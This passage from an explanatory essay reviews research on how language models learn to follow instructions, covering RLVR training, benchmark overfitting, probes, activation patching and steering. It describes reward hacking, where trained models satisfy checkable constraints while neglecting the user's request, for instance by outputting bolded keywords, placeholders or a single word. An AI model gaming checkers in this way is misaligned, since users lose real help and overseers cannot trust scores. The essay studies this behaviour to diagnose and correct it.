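The model was already good at layout and letter case, so leaving them out of training made little difference. It had much more to learn about length and keywords, and training on the other categories could not replace direct practice on these. That is evidence against a purely general disposition, though a model with such a disposition would also do poorly if it lacked practice in counting words or sentences.

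### Overfitting or harder constraints?

Pyatkin and colleagues conclude from the gap in scores between the benchmarks that most models overfit to IFEval's small set of constraints. But models may score lower on IFBench because its constraints are harder. The researchers deliberately chose challenging ones, and a careful person would also find it much harder to use only words with a prime number of letters than to avoid commas. Since IFBench's constraints are both less familiar and more difficult, the gap alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

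A more useful comparison keeps the tests the same and changes the training. Pyatkin and colleagues trained copies of Tülu on all 29 of their new kinds of constraint plus 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 of IFEval's. The IFEval score was highest with all 25, while the IFBench score depended much less on how many they included. IFEval's constraints were equally difficult each time, so practice with those particular kinds must have made the difference. This supports the claim that high IFEval scores partly reflect familiarity, but it doesn't show that unfamiliarity explains the low IFBench scores. To test that, someone would have to train a model on IFBench's own constraints and see whether it does as well on them as on IFEval's.

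A comparison of two training methods also suggests that much of the improvement was specific to familiar constraints. The researchers used the same prompts for RLVR and for direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. RLVR scored 10 points higher on IFEval (89.7 against 79.7) but only 1.3 points higher on IFBench (30.6 against 29.3).

There is also evidence that difficulty contributed to the gap. When Pyatkin and colleagues trained the base model Llama-3.1-8B to reason before answering, it scored 54.1 on IFBench, about 10 points more than Tülu, which has the same base model, but 4 points less than Tülu on IFEval. Reasoning gives a model time to plan and count, which should help most when the constraints are hard. The two models also differed in their earlier training, so this evidence is only suggestive, but unfamiliarity and difficulty probably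 both contributed.

### Adding constraints that programs can't check

Programs can't judge whether a response has a friendly tone. In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) used programs to check length, keywords and format, and a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, to judge content and style. They trained an earlier version of Tülu 3, which had learned only from demonstrations, on about 22,000 prompts, and its IFEval score rose from 68.4 to 84.5.

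The model improved on most of IFEval's categories, including some that Peng and colleagues count as absent from the training data. It improved more on categories that training had covered, such as length and keywords. We would expect this pattern if related constraints share skills. But "format" and "style" are broad labels, so some of the constraints counted as new may resemble ones in the training data.

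Peng and colleagues also trained a version of the model that was rewarded only for meeting constraints on content and style. Its IFEval score still rose to 76.2, slightly higher than the 74.7 it reached when rewarded only for meeting program-checked constraints. IFEval mostly tests the kind of constraint that programs check, so rewarding one kind of compliance improved another. This is some of the better evidence for a general disposition. However, the model was fairly rough to begin with, and reinforcement learning may have improved its responses in general. With the full method, its win rate on AlpacaEval, which tests overall response quality, rose from 7.9% to 22.0%.

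*RECAST* (2025) reports a similar mixture of general and specific learning. Models trained only on constraints that a program can check became worse at constraints that need a judge, and vice versa. But performance on the omitted type did not collapse, which the paper describes as partial evidence that models can handle new types.

### Meeting the constraint and neglecting the request

Pyatkin and colleagues trained Tülu with RLVR on checkable constraints, and its AlpacaEval score fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Its scores in mathematics and general knowledge fell by only one or two points, so it kept most of its ability, but it had started to prioritize the constraints over the request. One prompt asked how much a flower shop should lower its prices to maximize profit, and also required certain keywords, highlighted sections and at least 972 words. The model repeatedly printed the keywords in bold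 and never discussed the flower shop.

Researchers call this reward hacking, earning the reward in a way that defeats its purpose. Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *IFDECORATOR*, describe a simpler case. The user asks for the title of a blog post inside double angle brackets, and the model returns the placeholder "<<title>>". Guo and colleagues wrote trap prompts to detect such shortcuts and found shortcuts in 14.5% of responses. When they added a second model to check whether each response served the purpose of the request, the rate fell to 7.6%.

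Pyatkin and colleagues tried a similar remedy. A response that met at least some of its constraints gained a point if a separate reward model rated it highly as an answer, and lost half a point if not. This restored Tülu's AlpacaEval score to 31.6, but its IFBench score was only 30, compared with 44.6 before. Some of the difference may come from other changes to the training. Still, much of the apparent generalization to new constraints seems to have depended on the model neglecting the request.

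Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, found the same problem in published models. They compared three pairs of OLMo 3 models, each with one model from before RLVR and one from after. They measured how often each model met IFBench's constraints and asked other language models to rate how well it answered the request. In every pair, the later model met more constraints, but its answers were rated worse. OLMo 3's reinforcement learning also covered other tasks, so this comparison can't prove that the constraint rewards were responsible.

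Yoon and colleagues therefore trained five models themselves, on the data that Pyatkin's team had released. On average, the share of constraints met rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while the quality rating fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. The models gained most on IFBench's constraints about words, and the quality of their answers to those prompts also fell most. Constraints about words had the largest gain in Pyatkin and colleagues' table too, from 7.0 to 48.1, so part of that gain may also have come with a drop in answer quality.

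Among leading models too, those that met more of IFBench's constraints tended to answer the requests less well. Without a constraint, DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one prompt with a good explanation, which the judges rated 9.3. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model's whole response was "No. 0 1 2 3 4." The judges rated it 2, but the checking program gave it full credit.

Yoon and colleagues explain the problem with Bayes' rule. For a request $x$, a constraint $c$ and a response $y$,

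$$p(y \mid x, c) \propto p(c \mid x, y)\,p(y \mid x).$$

The first factor is high if the response meets the constraint, and the second if it is a plausible response to the request. The program rewards only the first. The researchers added a bonus for responses whose probability given the request alone stayed within a range set by the original model's answers. They gave no reward to responses above that range, which tended to be repetitive. Quality then stayed at 4.6, but the share of constraints met rose only to 34.6%, less than half the gain from the program's reward alone.

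### Obedience or pursuit of the reward?

One could describe these models as too obedient. The user did ask for exactly five numbers. Some constraints also make a good answer almost impossible. A summary in which each word starts with the next letter of the alphabet will be bad, so a low quality rating doesn't always mean that the model ignored the request.

But the request is an instruction too, and the models often neglected it when the constraint didn't require them to. Yoon and colleagues found that quality fell by an average of 1.3 points even on prompts where a model had met the constraint both before and after training. One prompt was to explain what a piece of code did without repeating any word more than five times. The original model explained the code and met the constraint. After RLVR, the model's entire answer was "config". A stronger tendency to follow instructions would not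 explain this change, because the first answer already did everything the user had asked.

A general tendency to comply should also carry over to requirements that RLVR did not reward. Yoon and colleagues tested this with ComplexBench, which scores each type of requirement separately. After RLVR, Tülu's score rose from 51.4 to 55.4 on format, the type closest to its training. Its score fell from 60.8 to 56.4 on requirements about meaning, and from 58.9 to 50.0 on the usefulness and accuracy of the answer. Across three such benchmarks and all five models, RLVR improved only 14 of 45 scores, while the version with the bonus improved 40 of the 45.

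So this training seems to have strengthened a fairly narrow habit of satisfying checkable constraints. This doesn't show that the models were pursuing the reward as a goal, because training makes rewarded responses more likely whether or not the model represents the program that scores them. None of these experiments looked for such a representation. A flawed checker could be used as a behavioral test. Suppose the program counts every hyphenated word as two, and the prompt says explicitly that each counts as one. A model that follows the instruction would count the user's way, even when it loses the reward by doing so. If it switched to the program's way during training, it would have learned to satisfy the checker instead of following the instruction, though even this would not show that it had the reward as a goal.

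## Looking for one signal of compliance inside the model

Most of the experiments so far judge a model by what it writes. Researchers can also look at its activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer. If training produces a single tendency to comply, the activations might contain a single sign of it, which should look the same whether the instruction concerns word counts, tone or forbidden words. Two teams searched for such a sign in small models. Neither found one that works for every kind of instruction, and they disagree about whether any sign of compliance is visible before the model starts to respond.

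### How probes work

Both teams used linear probes. To train one, researchers run many prompts through a model and record the activation $h$ at a chosen layer and token. They label each case, for example as a success or a failure, and fit a weight for each number in $h$:

$$\text{score} = w \cdot h + b.$$

The probe doesn't change the model. It has 4,096 weights, one for each number in a Llama-3.1-8B activation. These weights define a direction, and the probe's score measures how far along that direction an activation lies.

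A common measure of a probe is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(\text{score}_{\text{success}} > \text{score}_{\text{failure}}).$$

Suppose three successes score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two failures score 0.5 and 0.2. The success scores higher in five of the six success-failure pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1. When the model usually succeeds, a probe that always predicts success has high accuracy but an AUROC of only 0.5.

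A high probe score shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, trained probes to recover two hidden coordinates from a small network. Once the network was about 100 units wide, the probes worked as well with random, untrained weights as with trained ones. A probe can recover almost anything from a large enough set of random features. They studied simulations and vision models, but their mathematical argument is general.

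A probe can also succeed by picking up on the prompt's wording. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (*LLMs Encode Their Failures*, 2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would solve a problem, using activations from before it began to answer. For one small mathematics model, the probe's AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a classifier based only on which words the problem contained. For a 7-billion-parameter coding model, the figures were 0.90 and 0.84, so most of that signal was available from the text alone.

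### New tasks and new kinds of instruction

Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "know" internally when they follow instructions?*, looked for what they call an instruction-following dimension. They paired each of 100 tasks with five types of instruction, of the kind IFEval uses, to make 500 pairs. For example, a task might be to write a CV, with an instruction to include or avoid certain keywords. Because the tasks were the same for every type of instruction, a probe could not tell the types apart by subject matter, and the researchers could test new tasks and new types of instruction separately.

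The probe's AUROC at the first token of the response was 0.74 to 0.88 on tasks left out of its training. On instruction types left out of its training, the AUROC was 0.50 to 0.56, which is hardly better than guessing. Five types are few to learn a general pattern from, but a check with 25 types did not change the conclusion.

The good result on new tasks may be partly because a probe trained on several types of instruction can score well just by recognizing the type. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model succeeds on 90 of 100 prompts of one type and 30 of 100 of another. A probe that gives every prompt of the first type the same high score and every prompt of the second the same low score has an AUROC of 0.81, counting ties as half. This probe can't distinguish successes from failures within a type, so it would do no better than chance on a new type of instruction.

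Heo and colleagues also shifted the models' activations along the direction they had found. This raised the success rate slightly, but more than random shifts did, and did not make the responses worse as answers to the task. So the direction is more than a by-product of the probe. They found that it was more closely related to how a prompt was phrased than to how difficult the task or the instruction was. The direction therefore seems to reflect whether a model recognizes the requirement more than whether it is willing to meet it, since rephrasing a prompt gives the model no new reason to refuse.

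These signals may also miss small mistakes. Heo et al. (2025), in *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?*, tested ways of estimating whether a model has followed an instruction. Existing methods performed worst on subtle errors. Using the model's internal states helped somewhat but was still inadequate in more complex cases.

The failure on new types of instruction is evidence against one version of the general-disposition view, which predicts that a single probe should work for all types. *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (2025) found something similar for factual and other errors. Models have several directions that predict whether an answer is correct, each suited to a certain type of data and often nearly at right angles to the others. If models have no single signal for correctness, the lack of one for following instructions is less surprising.

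### Nine specialists and a generalist

Rocchetti and Ferrara asked the question more directly. Their nine tasks were to write a given number of characters or words, produce valid JSON (a data format), include a word, exclude a word, and match a requested topic, sentiment, level of formality or level of toxicity. They trained specialist probes for each task and general probes on all nine together. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. The table shows the probes' accuracy, averaged over probe types, layers and positions in the text.

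| Model | Parameters | Average of the nine specialists | General probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.71 | 0.63 |

Only some of the specialists worked on other tasks. Llama's topic probe, for instance, scored between 0.78 and 0.87 on sentiment and word exclusion. Rocchetti and Ferrara cite this partial transfer as part of their case that related tasks share skills, though topic and word exclusion are not obviously related.

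Their last test removed information. For a source task $B$, they trained a linear classifier, deleted its direction from the activations, and trained another on what was left. They repeated this until accuracy fell below 0.55. The deleted directions together hold nearly everything a linear probe could use to judge task $B$. They then deleted the same directions from the activations for a target task $A$ and measured how much the probe for $A$ suffered:

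$$\text{normalized drop} = \frac{a_0 - a_1}{a_0 - 0.5},$$

where $a_0$ is that probe's accuracy before the deletion and $a_1$ its accuracy afterwards.

If the probe for sentiment falls from 0.90 to 0.70 when the information about topic is removed, the normalized drop is $0.20/0.40 = 0.5$, meaning the probe has lost half of its advantage over guessing. A drop of 0 would mean it needed none of the deleted information, and a drop of 1 would mean it needed all of it.

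Most of the drops were small, and often one probe depended on another's information but not the reverse. In Llama, the topic probe depended on information about sentiment and word exclusion. Deleting the information the general probe used had little effect on most of the specialist probes. Rocchetti and Ferrara conclude that instruction following is the "skillful coordination" of many abilities rather than a universal mechanism.

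### Is there really no universal mechanism?

The table understates the gap between the general probe and the specialists, which at 4 to 8 points looks too small for so strong a conclusion. The averages cover the marker tokens between the prompt and the response, the body of the response, and the token that ends it. Every probe was close to chance on the marker tokens. If the three positions count equally, leaving out the marker tokens increases each gap by half, to about 6 to 12 points.

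A bigger problem is that the general probe can't settle the question, whether it does well or badly. A linear probe with thousands of weights can add together several unrelated directions, such as one for word counts and another for tone, so it could do well on all nine tasks even if they share nothing. It could also lose a few points because nine tasks are harder to fit than one, even if they do share something. Testing a probe on a kind of instruction it wasn't trained on is more informative. Rocchetti and Ferrara measured this transfer by accuracy, which depends on where the threshold between success and failure is set. Suppose that, along one shared direction, good and bad word counts score 3 and 1, while good and bad topics score 6 and 4. A probe trained on word counts will have a threshold of about 2 and classify every topic response as a success. Its accuracy on topics is 50%, but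 its AUROC is 1 because the good responses still score higher than the bad ones. Heo and colleagues used AUROC, so a misplaced threshold can't explain why their probes failed to transfer.

In the removal test, the deletion affects only the probe, because the model doesn't generate anything from the altered activations. So although the test is described as causal, it shows which information the probes need, not which information the model uses to comply.

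The tasks also group less neatly than one would expect if related tasks shared skills. Rocchetti and Ferrara grouped the tasks by how much information their probes had in common. In Llama, including a word and excluding a word fell into different groups, though they require nearly the same check, and sentiment shared a group with word count. In Gemma, including and excluding a word fell into the same group. No two tasks in any model were very similar. These results fit a patchwork at least as well as families of shared skills, unless the groupings are mostly noise.

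The largest of the three models had the smallest gap between specialists and generalist, and its signals were the most specific to instructions. When the researchers gave the models phrases to continue, such as "What a beautiful", most of the directions they had found were nearly inactive in Llama but often highly active in Qwen. The probes in Qwen must have been detecting general features of text. Rocchetti and Ferrara warn against inferring that larger models develop a more unified signal. Three models from three developers are too few to establish such a trend or rule it out, and the best models of 2026 are far larger than 8 billion parameters.

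The probes detect whether a text satisfies an instruction, so even a perfect version of the experiment would not have measured a tendency to comply. An examiner can see that an essay is over the word limit whether or not they would keep to the limit themselves. A model could have nine separate ways of checking its work and one tendency that makes it use all of them.

This method might miss a strong general disposition. As described earlier, to succeed, a model must recognize a requirement, be inclined to meet it and manage to do so. If a model is always inclined to comply, all of its failures come from the other two factors. A probe trained to separate successes from failures will then detect signs of a missed requirement or a lost count, which probably differ from task to task. It can't detect the inclination, because that is the same in both groups. So Heo and colleagues' result doesn't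 refute a general disposition either. It does show that there is no single internal signal of failed instructions, at least none that a linear probe can find in the models they studied.

### Is there a signal before the response begins?

Heo and colleagues could predict success at the first token, but Rocchetti and Ferrara found no signal before the response began, with accuracy near 0.5 on the marker tokens. Accuracy rose sharply once the response was under way, stayed between 0.85 and 0.95, and peaked at the token that ends the response. Rocchetti and Ferrara infer that models monitor their compliance as they write rather than planning it in advance.

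The appendix of Rocchetti and Ferrara's paper suggests a much simpler explanation. They passed a fixed set of texts through the model, each with a prompt, instead of having the probed models write new responses. Four language models had written some of the texts, and the rest came from existing datasets. For topic, sentiment, formality and toxicity, all the texts came from datasets, such as collections of news articles and product reviews. To get failures, the researchers took a response that was correct for one version of an instruction and paired it with another version, so a correct 20-word sentence became a failed attempt at a five-word one.

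This design rules out an early signal. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the end of the prompt depend only on the prompt. If the same prompt is paired with a correct response in half of the cases and an incorrect one in the other half, the activations at that point are identical in both, and no probe can do better than 0.5. Even if Llama had planned a five-word sentence in detail, that plan would not predict whether the attached response was correct, because Llama didn't write it. The later results can also be explained without assuming that the model monitors its compliance. Accuracy would rise as more of the response becomes visible and would be highest at the end, where the model has processed all of it.

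Other researchers do find early signals when models write their own responses. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained small neural networks on activations from the end of the prompt. These networks predicted features of the coming response with some success, including its length and which animal would appear in a story. Accuracy was high at the start, dipped in the middle and recovered near the end, a pattern similar to that of Heo and colleagues' probes. Base models also showed these signals. The signal for length was weaker than in tuned models, but the choice of animal could be predicted well above chance. These base model results roughly fit the elicitation view.

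How much a model settles in advance depends on what it is writing. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that in general text, probes predicted the word fragment eight places ahead no better than word frequencies did. It also seems to depend on how long the model can reason. When Lugoloobi and colleagues let the model gpt-oss-20b reason longer about mathematics, its success rate rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the AUROC of a linear probe on its activations before the answer fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more complex probe still reached 0.76, so part of the lost signal was still present but harder for a linear probe to read.

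A model's activations may well contain more information about its compliance once it is writing. Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, gave models short texts with yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence was grammatical. They used probes to measure how much information about the right answer the activations contained. In the tokens of the text, the amount barely depended on how the prompt presented the task and did not correlate with accuracy. In the tokens of the answer, it varied more and correlated fairly strongly with accuracy ($\tau = 0.62$, where 1 is perfect agreement). Blocking information from the instruction to the text had little effect, but blocking it to everything that followed made the answers worse. Instruction tuning also increased the information mainly in the answer tokens, which again fits the elicitation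 view. These results don't conflict with an early signal, since Waldis and colleagues did not try to predict whether a model would comply.

### Which of two instructions wins

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest among the probing experiments to measuring inclination, because it uses instructions that all the models can follow. It puts one constraint in the system prompt, where developers place their standing instructions, and an incompatible one in the user's message. For example, one might ask for JSON and the other for plain prose. Each of the eight models met the constraints at least 94% of the time when they didn't conflict, so inability explains little of what the models did when they conflicted.

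They then used activations at the last token of the prompt to predict which instruction the model would follow. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same model in which Rocchetti and Ferrara found no early signal, the best probe was right 97% of the time on a set balanced between the two outcomes. The right baseline is 80% rather than chance, because that is the score of a classifier given only the constraints in conflict, which one was in the system prompt, and the style of each instruction. The activations added 17 points to that baseline, and 20 and 16 points in two other models.

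So when a model could go either way, its activations can show which way it will go before it writes a word. Judging by the 80% baseline, though, the kind of constraint also mattered a great deal, and it would hardly matter if the model had a uniform tendency to obey the user or the developer. The researchers trained and tested the probes on the same 41 conflicts, so these results don't show whether the signal would carry over to a new kind of conflict, which is where Heo and colleagues' probes failed. The model was also following an instruction whichever side won, so the signal is about whom it obeys rather than whether it obeys.

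Balp-Straffon and colleagues also give a reason to be careful about calling any one direction "the" direction for compliance. They fitted probes to the same data in three standard ways. All three predicted the outcome well, with peak accuracies of 81%, 92% and 97%, but they pointed in very different directions. The average similarity between pairs ranged from 0.02 to 0.30, where 0 means at right angles and 1 means parallel. If three probes for one property can differ this much, finding different directions for word counts and for tone is weak evidence that a model handles them separately.

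## What happens when instruction representations are changed

Researchers test whether a model uses the information that probes find in its activations by changing the activations and seeing whether the output changes. They can also check whether a change derived from one kind of instruction affects only that kind or many others too, as we would expect if instruction following were a single disposition.

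### Copying an instruction into another prompt

The standard intervention is activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. *Patches of Nonlinearity* applied it to OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on eight simple tasks. Some of the tasks form pairs that share their questions and differ only in the instruction, such as giving an adjective's antonym or its comparative. For the antonym of "hot", the steps would be:

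1. Give the model the instruction followed by "hot", and save its activations at the full stop that ends the instruction.
2. Give it "hot" again with a filler token in place of the instruction, and note how highly it ranks "cold" as the next word.
3. Repeat step 2, but overwrite the filler's activations at chosen layers with the saved ones.
4. Check whether "cold" has moved up the ranking.

The right answer moved up, so the activations at a single punctuation mark carry enough of the instruction to help restore the task. The model computes these activations before it reaches "hot", the word the instruction applies to, so it must summarize the instruction without using that word.

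Patching two layers together usually did more than the sum of their separate effects:

$$f(\text{layers } i \text{ and } j) > f(\text{layer } i) + f(\text{layer } j),$$

where $f$ is the improvement in the right answer's reciprocal rank (1 divided by its position). When the question was whether an animal can fly, for example, layers 3 and 7 had a large effect together and much smaller ones alone. The measure itself could produce this pattern. Suppose that each of two patches makes the answer's position ten times better. Moving from 100th to 10th adds only 0.09 to the reciprocal rank, while moving from 100th to 1st adds 0.99. But the researchers found the same pattern in the raw scores that the model assigns to the answer, so the measure can't fully explain it.

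A likely reason is that later tokens read from the instruction's last token at every layer. A patch at layer 7 does not change the earlier layers, so "hot" passes through them without the instruction. Whatever the reason, a test that changes one layer at a time will underestimate how much the model relies on its summary of the instruction.

### A shared route with separate branches

The researchers also traced how this information reaches the answer through the attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each head, they followed only the connection to the token it attended to most, and they kept the paths that could place the right answer among the model's top 100 candidates. More of these paths usually started at the instruction's last token than at any other token.

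In the first layers, nearly the same heads were active for antonyms, comparatives and animal colors, but in later layers the active heads differed by task. *Patches of Nonlinearity* concludes that a shared mechanism builds the summary of the instruction, and that the summary then selects a task-specific route for processing the question.

This arrangement falls between the two main views. The shared first stage gives some support to the general-disposition view, since it would let a model take in any instruction it understands. But the routes that follow are separate, so a model could read an unusual instruction correctly and still have no route for carrying it out, as the patchwork view suggests. The view that related instructions share skills fits best if related tasks also share some of the later heads, but eight tasks are too few to test that.

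The evidence for the shared stage is weaker than it looks. Every instruction ended in a full stop or a colon, and the first layers may handle a full stop in much the same way whatever the instruction is. The researchers traced these paths only in the 1-billion-parameter models and did not intervene on them, so this part of the study, like a probe, doesn't show whether the paths affect what the model does.

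Base models formed similar summaries. Both before and after tuning, a probe could tell from the activations which task an instruction described, with over 98% accuracy across 200 rewordings of each. The test is easy, since most rewordings of the antonym instruction probably contain "antonym" or "opposite". According to the paper's introduction, tuning is indispensable for the summaries to select a route. Tuning did change which layers mattered. On the antonym task, the most effective combinations of three layers mostly included one of the last two layers in the tuned models and the first two in the base model. But patching also improved the right answer's rank in the base models, so their summaries must already have influenced the answer somewhat. The success of response tuning, which uses no instructions, also suggests that tuning strengthens an existing link.

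### Copying weights instead of activations

Activation patching shows where a signal has an effect, but not which of the model's weights produce it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, therefore copied weights from tuned Llama models into their base versions, one attention head or neuron at a time, and kept the prompt the same. They first found the direction in which an instruction, such as a request to write in capital letters, shifts the tuned model's activations. They then measured how much of the gap between the two models each component $c$ closed:

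$$E(c) = \frac{s(\text{base with } c \text{ from tuned}) - s(\text{base})}{s(\text{tuned}) - s(\text{base})},$$

where $s$ is the similarity between a model's activation and that direction. If the base model scores 0.2, the tuned model 0.6 and the patched model 0.3, the component has closed a quarter of the gap.

For capital letters, the weights that mattered most belonged to neurons in the early layers. Attention heads in the middle layers then gathered the signal and passed it to later neurons, which turned it into text. The middle heads seem to relay the signal rather than create it, because disabling a few of them badly damaged performance, but giving the base model their tuned versions recovered little of the tuned model's performance.

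The same three stages appeared in all six constraints the study examined, which also included avoiding commas and adding a title, but the components involved in each stage mostly differed between constraints. When Sun and colleagues restored the 2,000 early neurons they had identified for one constraint, performance usually improved most on that constraint, with smaller gains on some of the others. Training a model to write in capitals would therefore change partly different weights from training it to avoid commas.

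Like *Patches of Nonlinearity*, this study found a common layout with task-specific parts, but it found some of those parts in the early layers too. The results are compatible, because the earlier study compared only attention heads and Sun and colleagues found the early differences in neurons. The six constraints may also make instruction following look more orderly than it is. IFEval has 25 constraints, and the researchers left out the rest because their directions were too weak to use. Constraints that a model handles in a more scattered way, or barely handles at all, would be the most likely to be left out.

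### Strong and weak signals

In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest that wording affects a model's answer, even when the model represents the task in the same way, because some wordings activate that representation more weakly. They looked for attention heads whose outputs describe the task when translated into words. In Llama-3.1-8B, one head's output translates to "cities" both for "The capital city of Japan is" and for a list of examples such as "Korea: Seoul; Japan:".

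Across 17 tasks, an average of 73% of these heads appeared with both instructions and examples. Yang and colleagues took the heads' average activations from either kind of prompt and patched them into a bare prompt such as "Japan:". This recovered 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task. Activations from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect.

Prompts that led to wrong answers activated fewer of these heads, and less strongly. When asked who makes the Bluesmobile, a car from the film *The Blues Brothers*, the model sometimes named the film instead of Dodge, as if it were only free-associating. Replacing the heads' activations with amplified averages from successful prompts corrected some failures. An ambiguous example could also introduce a competing task. The example "Hwasong-6: North Korea" could pair a missile with either its maker or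 its country, and after it the model answered "America" for the Bluesmobile.

These results suggest that at least some of the losses from rewording come from a faint or confused signal about what the task is, which helps explain the losses without assuming a separate skill for each template. But the signal is specific to the task, and nothing in the experiment corresponds to a general signal to comply. The same head produces "cities" when the question is about capitals and "companies" when it is about who makes a product, and unrelated tasks often use different heads.

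Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, found much less sharing in the same model. They selected heads by how much each one raised the probability of the right answer, regardless of which words its output resembled. Only four heads were among both the 20 most useful for instructions and the 20 most useful for examples. Both findings can be true because they concern different heads, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the heads they identified are only part of the mechanism. Davidson's result also fits Wang and colleagues' earlier finding that a model trained on worked examples did badly with written definitions of the same tasks.

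### Steering toward one constraint at a time

Patching reuses activations from a particular run or an average of several. Steering usually adds a vector that represents the difference an instruction makes. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, built such vectors for IFEval's constraints. They paired each request, such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi", with a version that also asked for JSON, and compared the activations at the last token of the two prompts. If $x_i$ is the activation without the constraint and $x_i^+$ the activation with it, the steering direction is

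$$u = \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}, \qquad v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i^+ - x_i).$$

Averaging over many requests cancels most of what is specific to Messi and leaves the effect of asking for JSON. The researchers then added a multiple of $u$ at one layer, at every token, while the model processed new requests.

When the prompt did not mention the format constraint, four small models met it by accident about 10% of the time, and steering raised this to about 30%. When the prompt did state the constraint, the models already complied 60% to 90% of the time, and steering clearly helped two of the four. Raising the weight of a brevity vector from 0 to 20 and then 40 shortened the plot of an imaginary film from 324 words to 81 and then 23.

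The vectors seem to represent the content of an instruction more than the fact that someone gave one. The vector for answering in Urdu promoted words such as "Islam" and "Pakistan". The vector for leaving out a word made that word more likely, which Stolfo and colleagues solved by computing a vector for including the word and subtracting it. If each vector were mainly a push to comply, a vector made from requests to avoid a word should not have promoted that word.

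Adding a format vector at one layer and a length vector at another improved compliance with both constraints. The researchers used separate layers because earlier attempts to merge several vectors into one had mostly failed. The improvement on both constraints would fit a patchwork whose parts can operate side by side. The researchers did not test whether a vector for one constraint improves compliance with a different one, which would have been more informative about whether instruction following is a general disposition.

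Vectors from a tuned model also worked in its base version. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, they worked better than vectors computed from the base model. Davidson and colleagues found a similar transfer in three of their base models, though not in the Llama-3.2 models. In OLMo-2, vectors built from instructions became more effective after training on demonstrations and again after preference training, but the final reinforcement learning stage added little. The elicitation view explains these results well. On this view, the base model can already write JSON and respond to an internal signal for it, and tuning makes an ordinary request produce that signal more reliably.

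### Unnaturally large changes

Steering can change a model's answer without showing how the model normally reaches it. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, compared steering vectors with the changes that occur naturally in a model. They gave a Qwen and a Llama model prompts with examples scrambled to obscure the task, then tried several ways of restoring it. The table gives each method's effect on the right answer's advantage, as a share of the effect of copying the natural activations at the chosen layer and all later ones.

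| Change to the model | Qwen (present to past tense) | Llama (English to Spanish) |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the natural activation at one layer | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Add the steering vector at full strength | 54.4% | 82.4% |
| Add the same vector at the size of the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |

The full-strength vectors were 77 times the size of the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. At natural size, they had almost no effect. In Qwen, three other meaningful directions worked at least as well when scaled to the same size, so a strong effect did not show that the vector was the model's own representation of the task. The one-layer copy failed, which fits the finding in *Patches of Nonlinearity* that the layers work together.

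Smaller edits sometimes reveal what a model uses. Shih and colleagues also trained models to track a position through a series of moves, then changed the models' internal record of the current position while leaving the written record alone. The models usually applied the next move to the altered position. This is much better evidence of how the models normally work than a changed answer alone, because the edit's effect depended on the next move as the task's rules required.

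This objection applies more to some of the other studies than to others. Stolfo and colleagues scaled their format vectors so that the activation along $u$ matched its usual level when the instruction is present, so those vectors were not unnaturally large in that direction. But they chose the weights for brevity by hand, and Yang and colleagues amplified their activations, so those results may provide less evidence about normal processing. All these experiments used open models with at most 13 billion parameters, mostly on one-word answers or simple constraints, so they provide little evidence about today's largest models.

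### A vector for obeying anyone?

The most direct hint of a general component came from an experiment that didn't work as planned. Zeng (2025, *Who is In Charge?*) wanted to make Llama-3.1-8B favor the system prompt when it conflicts with the user. The model deferred more readily to claims of majority support, so Zeng took its average activations on conflicts involving such claims and subtracted its average activations on conflicts between system and user. Adding the resulting vector should have made the system prompt more persuasive.

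Zeng's steering vector pushed the model toward the same kind of response whether the system prompt or the user had asked for it. In one test, the system prompt required the word "like" at least 10 times in an explanation of linear regression, while the user wanted it fewer than twice. At low steering strength, the model used the word four times, which satisfied neither instruction. At higher strength, it used the word 20 times, which satisfied the system prompt. When Zeng swapped the two instructions, strong steering again produced more than 10 uses, which now satisfied the user. Zeng concludes that the vector strengthens instruction following regardless of the instruction's source.

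Either a general tendency to comply or a tendency to repeat "like" would explain this result. Because the two instructions were opposites, a change in either direction could bring the response into line with one of them. In the swapped case, the model repeatedly wrote "I's like a genius", using "like" 339 times and never explaining linear regression. On a question about the capital of China, the vector shortened the answer whichever side had asked for brevity, and at the highest strength the answer was "I is a fascinating city known at the West." Random vectors of the same size sometimes had similar effects. Zeng interprets this as a sign that many kinds of amplification increase compliance, but it could equally mean that any large disturbance changes the length of an answer.

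A cleaner experiment would remove the conflict. Researchers could build a vector from some kinds of instruction, then add it while the model handles other kinds that it understands but sometimes ignores, such as word limits, forbidden words and requests for a formal tone. If the vector raised compliance with all of them more than random vectors of the same size did, and the answers stayed useful, the simplest explanation would be a single tendency to comply.

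## Instructions that go against examples, habits or other instructions

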